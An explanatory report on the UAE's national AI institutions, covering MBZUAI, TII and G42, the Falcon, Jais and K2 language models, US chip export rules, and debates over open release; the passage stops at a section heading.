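# The UAE's national AI institutions: MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Falcon, Jais and K2 models

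## Why the UAE founded its own AI institutions, and what they depend on

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven small monarchies on the Gulf, is one of the few countries of its size whose public institutions build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Two institutions in Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil, build them. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models and, with two companies, the Arabic model Jais. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research laboratory, makes Falcon. Falcon and Jais first came out in 2023. The latest large release, MBZUAI's K2 Horizon of September 2026, is a set of six models that anyone can download.

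In 2017 the UAE launched a national AI strategy and became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One motive is to secure income after oil. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati strategists said they want AI to supply 20 percent of non-oil GDP by 2031. Some leaders seem to expect more than growth. A foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, believes AI will soon be able to do any human job. That account is second-hand, but it fits the scale of the spending, which CSIS put at tens of billions of dollars and possibly more than a hundred billion.

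The UAE builds its own models for AI sovereignty, which is a country's ability to build, run and change AI systems without another state's or company's permission. Economic diversification alone would not require them, because a country can earn money from AI by hosting data centres and renting models from abroad, as the UAE also does. At the launch of K2 Horizon, MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, argued that progress in AI depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, not just use it through another company's online service. He described the UAE as "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it" (MBZUAI, 2026).

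### The institutions and the people who run them

Abu Dhabi announced MBZUAI in 2019 as a graduate research university devoted to AI. In May 2025 the university launched the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the laboratory that now builds its models. The trade newsletter Middle East AI News describes a new site in Sunnyvale, California, as the institute's anchor. The other offices are in Abu Dhabi and Paris.

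In partnership with the federal human resources authority, the university is also training 80,000 federal employees as what it calls experts in agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, said at a Dubai trade fair in 2025 that a second programme, "7 to 70", targets the whole population, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Group 42 and OpenAI Executives Chart U.S.-U.A.E. AI/Tech Relationship at GITEX*.

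The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) has no degree students and is closer to the government than MBZUAI. It is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which Abu Dhabi set up in 2020 to direct the emirate's research and development. TII was founded the same year and works on cryptography, quantum computing and robotics as well as AI.

G42 is a company with close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs it, and CSIS describes its leadership and the government as deeply interwoven. Its subsidiary Inception develops Jais with MBZUAI and the US chip company Cerebras. Another subsidiary, Core42, sells cloud computing. In September 2025, G42 and MBZUAI launched K2 Think, the university's model for step-by-step reasoning.

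The overlap extends to the boards. Khaldoon Al Mubarak chairs MBZUAI's trustees, and Peng Xiao of G42 is a board member (MBZUAI, 2025). Both also belong to Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs. A handful of people therefore oversee the university, its main corporate partner and the emirate's AI policy. This makes coordination easy, but it also makes the university's prospects hard to separate from G42's troubles with Washington, described below.

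### Open weights and fully open release

Both institutions describe their models as open, which can mean two different things. A language model consists of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. A developer can publish only the weights, or also publish the materials used to produce them.

- **Open weights** let an outsider download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes. They do not reveal what text the model learned from, and they are not enough to rebuild it.
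- **A fully open release** adds the training data or the recipe for it, the code, the logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. With these an outsider can search the data for errors or test questions, follow how an ability developed, change the recipe, and repeat the training if they have enough chips.

A developer can publish a model's weights and still restrict their use through the licence. K2 Horizon's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification.

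Open weights complicate the case for a national model. If a Chinese or American company publishes good weights under a permissive licence, the UAE can run and change that model without asking anyone. But the weights alone don't enable it to make the next model, and it has no say in whether the company keeps publishing. The strongest case for building models at home is therefore that the UAE could make new ones without relying on foreign releases, but this is also the work that needs the most chips.

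### Which layers the UAE controls

Sovereignty over AI depends on the people who build a model, the data, the base model (the trained model that later ones are built from), the chips, and the legal right to use them. A country can have some of these without the others.

Data is the most secure of the inputs these institutions depend on, because no foreign government can easily take back training text once an institution has collected and cleaned it. Base models are the next most secure, because whoever holds the file of trained weights can keep running the model on any suitable hardware they own. MBZUAI now trains its own base models, and in January 2026 it presented K2 Think V2 as its first "fully sovereign" reasoning model because it was built on one of them.

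The UAE can pay for researchers, but it still depends partly on other countries to supply them. MBZUAI presents its three offices as a way to draw talent from the world's leading AI centres, and its staff in California are subject to US law and have many other employers to choose from. The course for 80,000 civil servants should produce competent users of AI, which a government needs, but few of them will go on to train models.

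The UAE makes no advanced AI chips. It buys them mainly from the US company Nvidia, subject to conditions set by US law.

### How access to chips came to depend on Washington

Since October 2023 the US has required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE. At the time, G42 was using both Chinese and American equipment, and the Biden administration had flagged the company as a security risk. In December 2023 G42 announced that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because, as Peng Xiao explained, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023).

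The evidence that G42 broke with China is good for its hardware but weak for its investments. G42 told CSIS researchers that it was scrapping Chinese equipment worth $1.7–2 billion, though a representative conceded that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials, who had their company's own deal with G42 to defend, said their staff had watched workers remove the Huawei machines. G42 also said that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese technology firms, but Bloomberg later reported that the stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which as of 2021 owned 40 percent of G42's data-centre builder Khazna, continued to work with Huawei.

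Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The deal came with a binding agreement involving both governments and gave Microsoft rights to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Late that year the US reportedly approved the export of Nvidia's H100 chips to a facility that Microsoft operated in the UAE.

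The sums grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres. G42 is building the campus, and the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster named Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The terms matter for sovereignty because Emirati laboratories have no automatic claim on the chips, even though the campus is in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the computing capacity was reserved for large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres.

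The agreement also did not deliver chips to G42 immediately. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the company still arguing in October 2025 that it could be trusted to own them, after reportedly missing out on the first approvals. In November, the US cleared G42 for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. TNW compares that with a partnership that allows up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, so the first clearance covered at most 7 percent of one year's limit. By February 2026, G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let US officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules.

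In July 2026 the US changed the UAE's legal status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave as reasons the country's standing as a major defence partner and its support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury. The rule itself, which appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for AI chips as the default and then exempts three groups:

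| Who may receive AI chips without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US acts to extend it |
| Eight US companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

To keep their approval past that date, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The American companies on the list have no such deadline for work in the UAE.

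The list does not name MBZUAI or TII. TII is part of a government council, so it looks more like an agency than MBZUAI, a publicly funded university, does, but the rule does not settle the status of either. If they are not exempt, they can apply for approval, seek a licence for each purchase, or rent computing power from a company that already has its chips. How they get computing power may matter more to these two institutions, which make the UAE's models, than anything reported about the campus.

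The position had become less certain by late 2026. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep their access; G42 declined to comment. Iranian attacks had also damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE during the war that began in February, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that officials now expected to spread most of the campus across the country and put parts of it underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 replied that work was going to plan, and in late October the first 200 megawatts were still due before the end of the year (*G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, EconoTimes).

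Then in November Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built personal relationships with Gulf leaders. Analysts interviewed for *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) expected the company to honour its existing contracts. Gulf governments were more immediately worried about Congress, where the upheaval had strengthened the push for several bills to tighten chip controls.

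### Partnership or a new dependence

Emirati officials acknowledge the dependence. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," one strategist told the CSIS researchers. But they argue that sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency. In Inc. Arabia's *Gamechangers*, Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, presents its cloud as a way for governments to use the most advanced AI without giving up control of their data or infrastructure. On this view, sovereignty depends on where the data is stored and whose law governs it. Officials also point out that the dependence runs both ways. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) stressed that the 2025 agreement includes investment in both countries. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was also one of the first four equity investors in OpenAI's American data-centre project. Some evidence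 supports the officials' position. In under three years, the UAE went from needing a licence for every shipment to having a standing exemption for its government.

TNW argues that G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and then its privacy from US inspection, may next give up its ownership, and has received only a temporary permission for each concession. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found significant gaps in how US policy on such deals handles governance, oversight and sovereignty. The permission is also politically vulnerable, because a later administration or Congress could take a different view of the arrangement. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule, which promises a favourable review of licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) noted that MGX had used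 a digital currency from a Trump family-linked company for a $2 billion investment.

By the definition given above, the critics are right that the UAE lacks sovereignty over chips, because its access depends on an exemption that another government grants, monitors and can withdraw. The officials are describing a weaker but still useful kind of control, over data and over how finished systems operate inside the country. G42 also gave up bargaining power to get better chips from American suppliers, because it could no longer turn to Huawei instead.

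If the US government let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, MBZUAI and TII would still have their data, their code and the weights of every model they had finished, and anyone who had downloaded those weights would still have them too. But both institutions would have difficulty with the next large training run and with serving models to the public at scale. Abu Dhabi does not rely only on its own models. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements there in November 2026 covering energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI.

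## The first Falcon and Jais models, and the dispute over open release, 2023–2024

TII released the first Falcon models in spring 2023, and Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras released Jais later that year. These are the oldest weights that Abu Dhabi would still have if its chip supply stopped. By late 2026, newer models from the same institutions had replaced both. They are still worth studying because their developers explained in detail how they built them, and because TII's frequent changes to Falcon's licence raised most of the arguments about what counts as an open release.

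### Falcon's bet on web text

Most developers at the time trained on a mixture of web pages and curated text, such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers, because they thought web text alone was too poor to produce a good model. But curated text is scarce, and each source needs its own processing and sometimes a licence. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) proposed that careful cleaning could make web pages good enough by themselves. Five of the nine authors worked for LightOn, a French company, and four for TII.

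They started from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and threw most of it away in stages:

1. They dropped pages from 4.6 million blocked domains, along with pages whose addresses contained words typical of pornography, gambling or fraud.
2. They extracted the main text of each remaining page, without menus and adverts, and kept only the English pages. This left 48 percent of the original documents.
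3. They discarded pages that repeated themselves or failed simple tests for natural language, such as the ratio of symbols to words, and cut stray lines such as counts of likes. This left 23 percent.
4. They removed near-duplicate pages with MinHash, a method that reduces each page to a set of numerical fingerprints and compares the sets. They used 9,000 fingerprints per page, where the makers of The Pile, a popular curated dataset, had used 10.
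5. They cut any passage of more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appeared word for word elsewhere.

A little over a tenth of the archive remained, still about 5 trillion tokens. The team did not use a trained model to judge quality, because such filters can remove writing by minorities without anyone noticing.

To test RefinedWeb, TII's researchers trained small models that differed only in their data. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on barely filtered web text averaged 52.7 percent on six language tasks. Filtering raised the average to 54.3, and deduplication then raised it to 56.2. The model trained on The Pile averaged 53.4. An older web dataset, C4, reached 55.7, and the researchers later conceded that its gap with RefinedWeb was too small to be conclusive. But C4 held only about 360 billion tokens, so RefinedWeb's main advantage was its size. The tests also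 left out programming, for which web pages are a poor source of training data.

Web text made up only a slightly larger share of Falcon's training data than of Meta's LLaMA's. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) puts the share at 84 percent for Falcon and 82 percent for LLaMA.

### The 7B, 40B and 180B models

TII trained Falcon in three sizes, each named for its number of parameters in billions. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

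| Model | Training tokens | Nvidia A100 chips | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 384 | 28.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 384 | 57.0 |
| Falcon-180B | 3.5 trillion | up to 4,096 | 70.6 |

The UAE owned Falcon-180B, but TII trained it on chips rented through the cloud service of Amazon, a US company. The connections between machines were slow for a training run of this size, so TII wrote its own training software to compensate. With 4,096 chips running at once, hardware failed often, so the team ran test calculations each time training started to find faulty chips.

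*Falcon Ascends* reported that in mid-2023 Falcon took first place from LLaMA on the leaderboard for open models run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon-180B one of the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. On their average of language tasks, it reached 99.5 percent of PaLM-2 Large's score. But on MMLU it was barely ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (70.0) and far behind GPT-4 (86.5), and on a programming test it scored 35.4 against GPT-4's 67.0.

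Small leads in these comparisons mean little, because the wording of a question can affect a score more than the choice of model. Falcon-180B's score on one science test rose from 63.7 to 83.5 when the researchers listed the possible answers in the question. They reported this and said they would now train on much more code than Falcon's 3 percent, use longer passages, and train for longer relative to the model's size. Falcon-180B typically needed eight high-end chips to run.

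Falcon was also weak in Arabic. When the team tested whether adding other languages would harm the model's English, it considered only languages in the Latin alphabet. The developers of Jais later tested Falcon-7B in Arabic, and it averaged 35.9 percent, compared with 33.6 percent for random guessing.

### Jais and the shortage of Arabic text

Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but a small share of the written web, and nearly 60 percent of the documents in Common Crawl are in English. In *Jais and Jais-chat*, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) collected about 55 billion tokens of Arabic from news, books, web pages and United Nations transcripts, roughly a hundredth of the amount of English in RefinedWeb. About 40 percent of the Arabic text came from a collection that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published, so the Arabic model also relied partly on another country's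 open release.

The team then machine-translated 18 billion tokens from English, mostly from Books3, a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site. This brought the Arabic total to 72 billion. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 260 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model they wanted. They made up the difference by going through the Arabic text 1.6 times, for 116 billion tokens, and adding 279 billion tokens of English and code, of which 232 billion were English.

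It was unclear whether adding English training data would help or hurt a model's Arabic, and the effect turned out to depend on the model's size. Adding English made models of 1.3 billion parameters or fewer worse at predicting Arabic text, but it made models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters better. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much English as Arabic beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. Larger models apparently have enough capacity to apply what they learn in one language to the other.

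The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model processes. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 splits an Arabic word into about four tokens on average, which makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process. The new tokenizer uses close to one token per word. The team trained the model on 16 Cerebras machines in a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42.

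The chat version of Jais averaged 48.4 percent across Arabic tests of knowledge, reasoning, misinformation and bias, clearly ahead of the weak open models that preceded it. BLOOMz, the best of these, scored 42.9 percent, and Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored 38.1. Most of the questions were translated from English tests, and fewer than 700 were originally written in Arabic, so the scores are weak evidence of knowledge of Arab culture. On 80 open-ended questions in Arabic, judged by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude each scored about 400 points more than Jais out of a possible 4,000. Jais was close to them in writing but much weaker in mathematics and code.

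For safety, Sahu and colleagues trained the chat model on about 6,000 provocative questions paired with harmless replies, and translated these into Arabic. They added about 1,000 Arabic examples drawn from websites on religion and politics, partly to teach the model to avoid certain sensitive topics in both areas. On their public chat site, they also added filters for offensive language and a standing instruction for Jais to refuse to write verses from the Quran and to "not say bad things about anything." They gave examples of the training's effect but no refusal rate.

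### How much computing each model took

Researchers estimate the computing behind a training run with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

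- Falcon-180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations
- Jais: 6 × 13 billion × 395 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations

TII's figure for Falcon-180B, 43,500 petaflop-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second), also converts to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Falcon-180B therefore took about 120 times as much computing as Jais, because it had 14 times the parameters and was trained on 9 times as many tokens. More chips alone would not have closed that gap for an Arabic model, because Jais's developers had already used all the Arabic text they had, and repeated it.

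### Falcon's changing licences

The first licence for Falcon-40B, in May 2023, let anyone download, change and share the model, but commercial users had to apply for permission (TII, 2023). Unless TII set another rate, they owed 10 percent of their yearly revenue from Falcon above $1 million, so a company that earned $3 million this way in a year would have paid $200,000. The same terms covered any model that a user trained on Falcon's outputs.

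On 31 May TII dropped these terms and moved Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no royalty. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII gave "global demand for inclusive access to AI" as the reason. Jais also came out under Apache 2.0.

In September TII tightened the terms again for Falcon-180B. The licence, which appears with its successors in TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), was free for ordinary users but restricted "hosting use". A company that wanted to offer others shared access to the model, as cloud providers do, needed a separate agreement. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explained that companies could still build Falcon-180B into their own products, sell those products, and run them on rented machines.

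The licence also bound users to an acceptable use policy that TII can rewrite at any time. In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, the user wrh00 asked whether this let TII "effectively nullify" the permission it had granted. The worry is fair, because the licence calls its copyright grant irrevocable but makes it subject to terms that include the latest version of the policy. In practice the policy has been short. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 2 bans illegal uses, harm to minors or other living beings, harmful falsehoods, and attempts to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others." The word "disparage" could cover a good deal of political satire. The December 2024 policy for Falcon 3 has the same four bans.

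TII dropped the hosting clause with Falcon 2 in May 2024 but kept the policy that it could change. The general licence it wrote that December, which it can attach to any model, also includes such a policy. Falcon-H1, its main model of 2025, carries TII's own licence too. *Falcon*, an entry in the OSAI Index, an academic index of AI openness, classed that licence as "not an open license" in September 2025.

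TII nevertheless continued to call its models open source. Critics objected because, by the usual definition, an open-source licence may not restrict who uses the software or for what. Alek Tarkowski's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), published by Open Future, treated the release as a case of "openwashing", using the language of open source for something more limited. Tarkowski was more troubled by the hosting clause, which kept cloud companies from competing, than by the bans on harmful uses, which some supporters of openness accept as a way to manage risk. Amazon, whose cloud TII had used to train Falcon-180B, did not seem bound by the clause, but Tarkowski inferred this from its offering the model to customers, since the terms of its partnership with TII were not public. In *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, a Hugging Face discussion, one user wrote that it was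 "quite disappointing" to see TII return to restrictive licensing.

The second objection concerns what a developer publishes, whatever the licence. TII released 600 billion of RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens, or 12 percent, and the OSAI Index found no training code for Falcon. So even Falcon-40B, released under Apache 2.0, had open weights but was well short of fully open. One reason developers hold back their data is the risk of copyright claims, which Jais's developers would invite by publishing the text they took from Books3.

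### Should a state release weights at all?

Independence from foreign providers, the usual argument for releasing weights, benefits other countries more than the one that releases them. TII could run Falcon at home without publishing it, but a ministry in Kenya or Morocco needed the published weights to run the model on its own machines, without depending on OpenAI or Abu Dhabi to keep the service going. Tarkowski replied that such users still need someone's computers, so open models can bring new customers to the large cloud companies. This is true of Falcon-180B but much less so of Falcon-7B, which ran on an ordinary Apple laptop chip.

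Release also lets outsiders test a model properly. Almazrouei and colleagues argued that it would draw in a wider community to improve "the safety and reliability of large language models." The Jais project's main tests compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. The team could compute these for Falcon, Llama 2 and BLOOMz because it had their weights, but for ChatGPT and Claude it had to rely on using GPT-4 to judge their written answers. Eric Xing made a version of this argument for release at the launch of K2 Horizon. Weights alone allow only part of that scrutiny, and MBZUAI later released far more with K2.

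The clearest gain for the UAE is influence. A TII statement quoted in Gulf Business' *UAE's Falcon 40B AI model is now royalty free* described free access as "strengthening the UAE's position as a global AI leader." Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed the AI unit at TII, told the Malaysian news agency Bernama, "We are committed to using technology to unify humanity and future-proof our world." The Falcon-180B licence required anyone who made a public statement about a model built on Falcon to credit TII in a set form of words. This influence doesn't last by itself, because users of a free model can switch to another at no cost.

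The main objection to open release is that no one can undo it. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can repair or withdraw the model for everyone. TII can change its use policy, but it cannot fix or recall the copies people have already downloaded. Better licences do not answer this objection, because the permanence that worries critics also makes users independent. The better answer is to test models before publication and set a higher bar for releasing more capable ones. The models of 2023 could do little harm by current standards, so their safe release is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe to release.

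A related objection is that users can remove a model's safeguards. Users of the first Jais hardly needed to, because its developers also published the base model, which had no safety training. The filters and standing instructions applied only on the chat website. TII likewise released Falcon-180B mainly as a base model and advised users to add their own protections. The defence is that businesses can add safeguards suited to their own languages and customers. This is reasonable for honest users but does nothing to stop dishonest ones. A developer can restrict dishonest users only by limiting what the model is able to do, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

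The last objection applies to states in particular, since a government could spread its own values through a model that other people build into their products. The makers of Jais made choices of this kind when they wrote thousands of question-and-answer pairs about the UAE and its region and trained the model to avoid some topics in religion and politics. Their tests don't show whether this biased its answers politically, because they covered common misconceptions and stereotypes about groups such as races and religions, not sympathy for a government. Release helps more than it hurts here, because a researcher can put the same political questions to the base model and the chat model, see what the tuning changed, and train the chat model further to reverse it. However, people who use a finished product may not know which model it contains.

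### Falcon 2, Falcon 3 and the Falcon Foundation

In 2024 TII shifted its focus from larger models to more efficient ones. Falcon 2 had only 11 billion parameters and included a version that could interpret images, and TII reported that it outperformed Meta's Llama 3 8B. Abu Dhabi also set up the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to promote open-source AI, though TII continued to release Falcon under its own licences. Falcon 3 followed in December. Its 7B version could handle about 32,000 tokens at a time, 16 times as many as the first Falcons, and NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* lists its languages as English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, still without Arabic.

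## The K2 models: from a foreign base model to a fully open release, 2025–2026

MBZUAI went further than TII in opening its models. In 2023 it helped start LLM360, a project devoted to fully open releases. LLM360 released the first K2 model, which has 65 billion parameters, in 2024.

### K2 Think and its Chinese base model

MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in September 2025. They built it on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

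The team first fine-tuned Qwen on long worked solutions to teach it to reason at length before answering. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems whose answers a program can check, and training made successful approaches more likely. K2 Think also used extra computing on each question. A separate model wrote a short plan, K2 Think produced three answers, and another model picked the best. MBZUAI reported an average score of about 68 percent on four sets of competition mathematics problems and said the system matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

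Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed K2 Think's reported results within days. They found that at least 87 of the 173 problems in the largest of the four test sets also appeared in K2 Think's training data. This set accounted for about two-thirds of the weight in the average. They also objected that K2 Think had three attempts and outside help while the models it was compared with had neither, and that MBZUAI had run GPT-OSS at medium instead of high effort. In their own tests, K2 Think was competent but fell short of the models it was supposed to match.

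The overlap between the training data and the test problems is the more serious objection. Using three attempts and a planner is a fair way to build a product if its makers disclose it, but a score on problems the model was trained on may partly reflect memorization. The critics could find the overlap because K2 Think's makers had used public datasets.

### What "fully sovereign" meant

Alibaba had not published the training data for Qwen, K2 Think's base model, so MBZUAI could not examine that data or make K2 Think fully open.

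In December 2025 IFM, the university's model-building laboratory, released K2-V2, a replacement with 70 billion parameters. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the model as built from scratch, better than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and close to the much larger Qwen3-235B. MBZUAI used it as the base for K2 Think V2, its "fully sovereign" reasoning model of January 2026, so an Emirati institution now controlled every stage of training.

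IFM still used a foreign model to produce fine-tuning data. It published 9.5 million example conversations with K2-V2, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers in them, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the next generation.

### The six K2 Horizon models

IFM released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026. The smallest model is meant for phones and watches, the middle ones for laptops and an organisation's own servers, and the 375B flagship for machines with several high-end chips. The token counts below come from *Jais 3* (2026), the paper on the Arabic models IFM later built from this family. The last column is calculated with the rule of six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for a given token.

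| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Estimated pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 36B | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| 375B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

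By this estimate, the flagship used slightly more than half as much computing as Falcon-180B (3.8 × 10²⁴ operations) and half as much as the 32B model in the same family. All six models together used about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice as many as Falcon-180B.

The estimate leaves out the stage after pretraining, when IFM trained the flagship on another 1.9 trillion tokens of longer and more carefully chosen text, which adds about 13 percent. It also omits fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, small-scale experiments, the computing used to generate synthetic data, and training that IFM discarded. IFM returned the flagship to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually because its prediction error had suddenly jumped. Near step 199,500, the error kept jumping after each restart until engineers went back another 3,500 steps.

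### Routing between experts

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps to process every token. The 375B model is a mixture of experts. In 58 of its 61 layers, the part that transforms each token separately consists of 192 small networks, the experts, and one shared network that is always on. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the top eight process it. The layer adds up their results:

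output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + p₈E₈(x) + S(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) to E₈(x) are the results from the chosen experts, p₁ to p₈ are the weights the router gives them, and S(x) is the shared network's result. Because different tokens go to different experts, the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

This reduces computation but not memory use, since the machine has to hold all 375 billion parameters. The weights take up 758 gigabytes. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* describes a tested setup with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A ministry that wanted to run the flagship itself would still need hardware subject to US export rules.

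The 36B model also uses routing inside attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Attention compares the current token with each earlier one to decide how much each matters, then blends their "values", which are the information each token passes on. Normally a layer computes those values with one fixed set of parameters. IFM's version, Mixture-of-Value Attention, has 64 sets, and a router picks four for each token:

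value = p₁φ(xW₁) + p₂φ(xW₂) + p₃φ(xW₃) + p₄φ(xW₄)

Each W is one of the chosen sets of parameters. The function φ is nonlinear, so the mixture can express more than a weighted average of the four sets could. The model stores only the finished value, so long documents take up no more memory than before.

Late in pretraining, the 36B model scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points below the dense 32B model on four standard tests, while using about one-seventh as many active parameters. That is a strong result for routing in general, but it doesn't show how much the new kind of attention contributed, because the 36B model also has ordinary experts and a modified attention gate.

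IFM also trained add-ons that speed up the model by proposing several tokens at once. The main model checks these proposals, so the quality of its answers stays the same. At launch MBZUAI reported a speedup of roughly three times, but the technical report gives a maximum of 2.2 times.

### Ten trillion tokens written by other models

The makers of Falcon had bet on filtered web pages. IFM kept a large share of web text but added about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of it from GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It came from three main sources:

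- **Mathematics.** The two models solved problems from a collection of about 250 million. GPT-OSS then rewrote many of the solutions as study guides, interviews or debates.
- **Programming.** IFM had no comparable collection of programming problems, so GPT-OSS wrote 259 million tasks. Each prompt combined one of 1,304 known algorithms, a scrap of real code and random settings for such things as difficulty and subject.
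- **Reasoning and planning.** IFM took about 6 million questions, found eight relevant documents for each, and had GPT-OSS write texts from them in a set form, such as a legal memorandum or a counterfactual argument. This produced 3.2 trillion tokens.

IFM used the random settings to keep the models from repeating themselves. It checked for repetition by compressing the results, because repetitive text shrinks more. The final reasoning texts shrank about as much as natural text, while an early version made without the settings or the search step shrank more. Some repetition remained. GPT-OSS ended 73 percent of its programming tasks by wishing the reader good luck, and IFM had to remove these endings.

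IFM did not check most of the answers. It argued that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. The flagship scored 92.5 percent on a 2026 mathematics competition before its final training, so the errors clearly did not prevent strong performance. Measuring how much they hurt performance would require a comparison with a model trained on checked solutions.

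IFM's choice of mixture is better supported, though it too rests on a forecast. Among test models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture heavy in question-and-answer data scored best, with 40.5 against 36.6 for one heavy in web text. IFM then used the results of many small runs to predict scores at full size, about 31 billion parameters. It chose the web-heavy mixture, which was predicted to score 57.4 against 55.1 for the other.

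IFM no longer starts from Alibaba's weights, but it still depends on foreign models, because it trained its own on synthetic text written by an American and a Chinese model. For fine-tuning it used two newer Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as teachers and found that the stronger teachers improved the result. IFM can keep using all four because their weights are open, but improving further this way will require better teachers, which for now come from abroad. It has begun to reduce this dependence by giving a teacher hints from the known solution on the hardest tasks, which raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54 to 73 percent.

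### How good K2 Horizon is

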